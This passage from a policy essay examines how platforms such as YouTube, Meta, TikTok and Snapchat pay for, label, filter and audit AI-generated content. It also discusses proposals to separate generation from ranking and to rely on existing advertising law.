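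The website clause would also have connected distribution to production, because a publisher that needs Meta to reach readers would have had to let Meta use its articles to build products that might compete with them. On 16 October, Meta deleted the word "train" from the clause and limited it to advertising and business products, which could still include ad generators. If Meta settles the dispute with publishers, the clause on AI edits could return and receive much less attention.

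### What platforms pay for, label and filter

Platforms can influence production most directly by deciding what they pay for. YouTube clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn money through its partner programme, though carefully made AI videos can still qualify. In December 2025, it closed Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that made fake trailers by mixing real film footage with AI images and had more than a billion views between them. YouTube had stopped their ad income earlier that year, then restored it when they began labelling the videos as fan-made or concept trailers. The labels later disappeared. The case shows that YouTube enforces its rules, but also that a producer can comply just long enough to get its income back.

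Meta announced similar measures for Facebook in July 2025. Accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work temporarily lose access to payments, and Facebook shows all their posts to fewer people. Meta said that in the first half of that year it had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators and acted against 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. These figures don't show what share of such accounts remained. An originality rule works better against copied files than against generated imitations, because a program can use a popular clip to generate fifty new ones with the same story without reusing any frames.

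TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content and since late 2025 has offered users a control for seeing less of it. The control can miss AI-generated videos that neither the creator nor TikTok's systems have labelled. LinkedIn has relied more on ranking generic AI posts lower in the feed than on payment rules.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists measures at other companies. Snapchat said that in Spotlight, its short-video feed, it would no longer recommend videos made entirely with AI. Users can still post them, so the measure limits the videos' reach, but reduces supply only if producers stop making them. Pinterest lets users limit AI-generated content in their feeds. Egbon (2026), in the Engadget article *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms*, found in November that some platforms still had no such tools and left users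 to filter content themselves.

Labels on ads can be easy to miss. According to Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, the company has used software since June 2026 to detect ads made or edited with other companies' AI tools. It puts an "AI Info" label in a panel that people open from the ad's three-dot menu, so someone who only watches the ad won't see it. Under the EU's Article 50, people must learn that a deepfake is artificial "in a clear and distinguishable manner" when they first encounter it, so a label in a menu would probably not be enough for a deepfake ad. *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta updated its tags in July to give more detail about which ads include AI-generated elements, whether from its own tools or others.

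### When a platform polices what it profits from

These rules depend on companies that may lose money by enforcing them. Suppose low-quality machine-made clips make up 10% of viewing on an app, and the company removes half of them. If viewers spend 80% of the freed time on other clips and the rest elsewhere, total viewing falls by 1%. A company with Meta's ad revenue of $59.4 billion a quarter would lose about $600 million a quarter if revenue follows viewing. The benefits, such as greater trust, take longer to appear and are harder to measure.

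Meta's handling of fraudulent ads suggests that concern for revenue can affect enforcement. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. According to one document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive, and said the 0.15% was not a hard limit. Fraud is a different problem from dull or repetitive clips, but a company that is reluctant to act against fraud has even less reason to act against clips that are legal and popular.

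Deezer, LinkedIn and Snapchat have chosen to recommend less machine-made content, but their incentives differ from those of a company that runs an ad-funded feed and also generates clips. Deezer sells subscriptions, and bot-played tracks divert royalties from musicians. LinkedIn depends on professionals who want to hear from one another. The conflict of interest is therefore probably strongest where a company earns money from every extra minute of use, has its own generator, and decides which content counts as low quality.

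Hutchinson points out that many platforms also promote AI tools while trying to limit the output. Instagram, for example, removed an option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles. A company can quickly remove a feature that causes a public dispute, but it has less reason to remove one that slowly makes a feed more repetitive while viewing time continues to rise.

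### Auditing the whole loop

One proposal is to audit the generator and the ranker together, because two systems can each look acceptable alone and still have a large effect in combination. In a hypothetical test, an auditor creates four groups of viewers and measures what share of each group's feed is in the most common style after three months.

| | Ranker ignores recent clicks | Ranker learns from recent clicks |
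|---|---|---|
| Generator ignores recent clicks | 10% | 15% |
| Generator learns from recent clicks | 14% | 30% |

The ranker alone adds 5 percentage points and the generator alone adds 4. If two auditors each tested one system and added their results, they would expect about 19%, but the full loop reaches 30%.

A company that makes its own clips could run this test by keeping each group's clips and data separate. The DSA's yearly audits could include it, though the Act doesn't specifically require it. The main objection is that a regulator would have to decide how much narrowing is too much, and people reasonably disagree about that. Platforms choose and pay their DSA auditors, who may prefer checking paperwork to running a costly experiment. If the producers are outside companies, the auditor can't control their software and so can't test part of the loop.

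Access to data would let researchers look for problems that an auditor wasn't asked to examine. Since 29 October 2025, Article 40 of the DSA has let researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. To study a loop, they would also need the data that shaped each item's brief, which the platform may not hold. Companies can object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or weaken security, and viewing records are sensitive even without names. Access also depends on enforcement, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

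### Separating generation from ranking

A stronger proposal is to stop one company from both generating and ranking content, or at least to separate the two activities. US television had a similar restriction. From 1970 until the 1990s, federal rules largely barred the big networks from owning a financial interest in the prime-time programmes they bought from outside producers. Lighter rules could ban a ranker from favouring its owner's clips, or stop a generator from using individual viewing data. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars designated gatekeepers, including Meta, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies, but it is unclear whether a single generated clip counts as a product or service.

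Separation would reduce the conflict of interest and give outside producers a fairer chance in the feed, but it wouldn't end the loop. Demand Media never owned Google, and the supplement sellers don't own TikTok; they only needed to see what did well. Separation could even remove useful controls. A company that runs both systems can reward its generator for accuracy, as Baidu does, or pay creators a bonus for neglected genres, while a separate generator company might see only clicks. Separation is therefore a much stronger remedy for self-preference than for narrowing.

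### Relying on laws that already exist

Some would rather enforce existing consumer and advertising law. A false claim that a supplement cures liver disease is unlawful whether a person or a program wrote it. The US Federal Trade Commission doesn't need to prove that an advertiser meant to deceive, and competitors can also sue, as Humann did over the beetroot videos. Regulators could apply these laws now, without defining AI or deciding whether a company is an editor or a host.

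Newer advertising laws can leave gaps when software acts by itself. A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. It applies to someone who produces or creates an ad and has actual knowledge that it contains such a performer. If a platform's software added a synthetic presenter without telling the advertiser, the advertiser would lack that knowledge, and the platform could argue that it had only carried the ad. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring disclosure from whichever company switched the feature on.

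Existing law also mostly deals with one item at a time, after the harm is done. A regulator might need months to build a case against one seller, while a program can replace a banned video the same day. A feed that shows thousands of accurate, lawful clips on the same subject breaks no advertising rule.
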